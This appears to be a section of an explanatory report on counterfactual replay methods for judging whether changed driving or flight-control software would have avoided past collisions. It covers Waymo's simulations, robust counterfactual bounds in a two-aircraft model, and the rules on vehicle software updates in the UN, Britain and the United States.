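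*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes a two-stage replay of events in which a test driver took over from the software. Waymo simulated what the software would have done without the takeover. It then checked whether the simulated car overlapped with the recorded positions of other road users and, if necessary, simulated their behaviour too.

Simulating reactions only after a replay shows an overlap removes many false rear-end collisions, but it can't reveal new collisions that those reactions would cause. Suppose a pedestrian waited at the kerb because the recorded car was approaching fast. If new software slowed the car down, she might think it was letting her cross and step into the road. A replay that leaves her on the kerb shows no overlap, so her reaction is never simulated.

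In the fatal-crash replays, Scanlon and colleagues assumed that the other driver took no avoiding action, even if that driver had tried to avoid the real crash. They call this assumption generally conservative because drivers often brake or steer away, which would make the collision easier to avoid. It isn't always conservative. In one head-on case, the Waymo Driver moved to the right within its lane and let the oncoming car pass, but an oncoming driver who woke up and swerved might still have hit it.

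A bigger limitation is that the surrounding traffic was generally unknown. The Waymo Driver had to brake or steer sharply in 12 of the 32 responder cases where it avoided the collision, and the simulation can't show whether an unrecorded car would then have hit it from behind. The 82% is therefore the share of original collisions avoided, and some of the sharp manoeuvres might have caused new ones.

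The drawback of simulating everyone's reactions is that the answer then depends on a model of human behaviour. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says that the company developed a model of normal human behaviour for this purpose and calls the subject an active area of research. *XMind* notes that learned driving simulators still have difficulty predicting how a scene would unfold under different actions.

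Simulated drivers can even accelerate when real ones would brake. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compares simulated crashes with real ones, in which drivers brake harder as the collision approaches. Its own simulator, CrashSim, reproduces this pattern, but in two competing simulators the other vehicle mostly accelerates into the conflict. A driving system tested in those two simulators would probably look more dangerous than it is.

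An analyst can replay the crash with other road users keeping to their recorded paths, then with them reacting at several plausible reaction times. If the new policy avoids the crash in all these replays, the conclusion that it would have prevented the crash is fairly secure. If it avoids the crash only when the driver behind reacts within 0.7 seconds, the analyst should report that condition with the result.

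### Two aircraft approaching each other

The problem is simpler for aircraft, because fewer of them are nearby and there are fewer ways to avoid a collision. Lally and colleagues tested their counterfactual bounds on a small model in which two aircraft approach each other on a grid. The controlled aircraft moves forward one cell per step and can try to climb, descend or stay level, and each manoeuvre succeeds with a fixed probability. The other aircraft climbs, descends or stays level independently. The controlled aircraft gains 100 points for reaching the far side and loses 100 for a collision, with smaller rewards for keeping the aircraft apart.

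In their first paper, Lally and colleagues sampled 100 recorded flights under a random policy and looked for a better policy for each. They compared their robust policy, which is optimized for the worst noise mechanism that fits the model, with the best policy under the Gumbel-max model. In the worst case, the robust policy's total reward averaged −99 and the Gumbel-max policy's −221. As with sepsis, the robust policy was bound to do better in this comparison because it is optimized for the worst case. The rewards also varied greatly between flights, with standard deviations of about 400, and they can't be converted into collision rates because they include the rewards for distance.

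The choice of mechanism made no difference on some flights. The researchers studied three flights more closely. On one that had reached the far side safely, both policies kept the recorded actions. On two that had ended in collisions, both policies did better than the recorded actions and earned the same rewards as each other.

The assumptions behind the bounds affected the results more here than for sepsis. With both counterfactual stability and counterfactual monotonicity, the robust policy's average worst case was −104 on a second set of 100 flights. It fell to −182 without monotonicity and to −187 without either assumption, but the average width of the probability bounds barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. Lally and colleagues suspect that monotonicity mainly narrows the bounds on transitions that end the flight, such as collisions. An investigator should therefore check how an assumption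 affects the conclusion, since the bounds on important transitions can change substantially with little effect on the average width.

In October 2026, Lally and colleagues repeated the exercise with a model learned from 100,000 simulated flights. The recorded policy was better this time, choosing a random action only half the time, so the rewards aren't comparable with the earlier ones. They judged all three policies by their worst case under the true transition probabilities:

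| How they found the policy | Average worst-case reward |
|---|---|
| True probabilities, all mechanisms | −11.1 |
| Learned probabilities, all mechanisms | −24.6 |
| Learned probabilities, Gumbel-max only | −78.3 |

Learning the model from data lost about 13 points and relying on one noise mechanism lost another 54, so the causal assumption was the larger source of error for this model. The Gumbel-max approach also often underestimated how many actions the pilot or autopilot would have had to change to reach a given reward. It took 293 seconds per flight on average, compared with 10 for the bounds.

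The model has the same weakness as a traffic replay with fixed behaviour. The other aircraft's probabilities of climbing and descending stay the same regardless of the controlled aircraft's actions, although the bounds allow its move on a particular occasion to depend on what the controlled aircraft does. Real airliners carry collision-avoidance systems that coordinate, so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend. If the first aircraft had climbed instead of descending, the second would probably have received an instruction to descend. A model for investigating a real near miss would have to include this coordination in its transition probabilities.

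### What the rules require after a software change

UN Regulation No. 156, which applies in the European Union, Japan and elsewhere, covers software updates to vehicles. A manufacturer must have a certified system for managing updates. Before each release, the manufacturer must assess and record whether the update affects any function that the authorities have approved, or anything else needed for safe driving. If the update affects an approved function, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority, which may extend the approval or require a new one. The regulation doesn't set a maximum collision rate or specify how to show that the new software drives as safely as the old.

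UN Regulation No. 157 sets performance requirements for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways. Its guidance includes a reference driver, a model of a competent and careful human, for situations such as another car cutting in. This driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. If the reference driver could have avoided a collision, the automated system should avoid it too. The manufacturer may therefore have to show again that the car meets this standard after an update that changes how it responds to a cut-in.

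Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a similar benchmark. It requires the government's safety principles to aim for automated vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It also keeps the company behind an authorised vehicle responsible for it after an update.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal law doesn't require approval of new driving software before release. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can investigate crashes, and a company must recall vehicles with a safety defect, often by issuing another software update. Most federal scrutiny therefore comes after the change. An aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, needs the regulator's prior approval for any major change to an aircraft's certified design, including software changes that appreciably affect how the aircraft operates.
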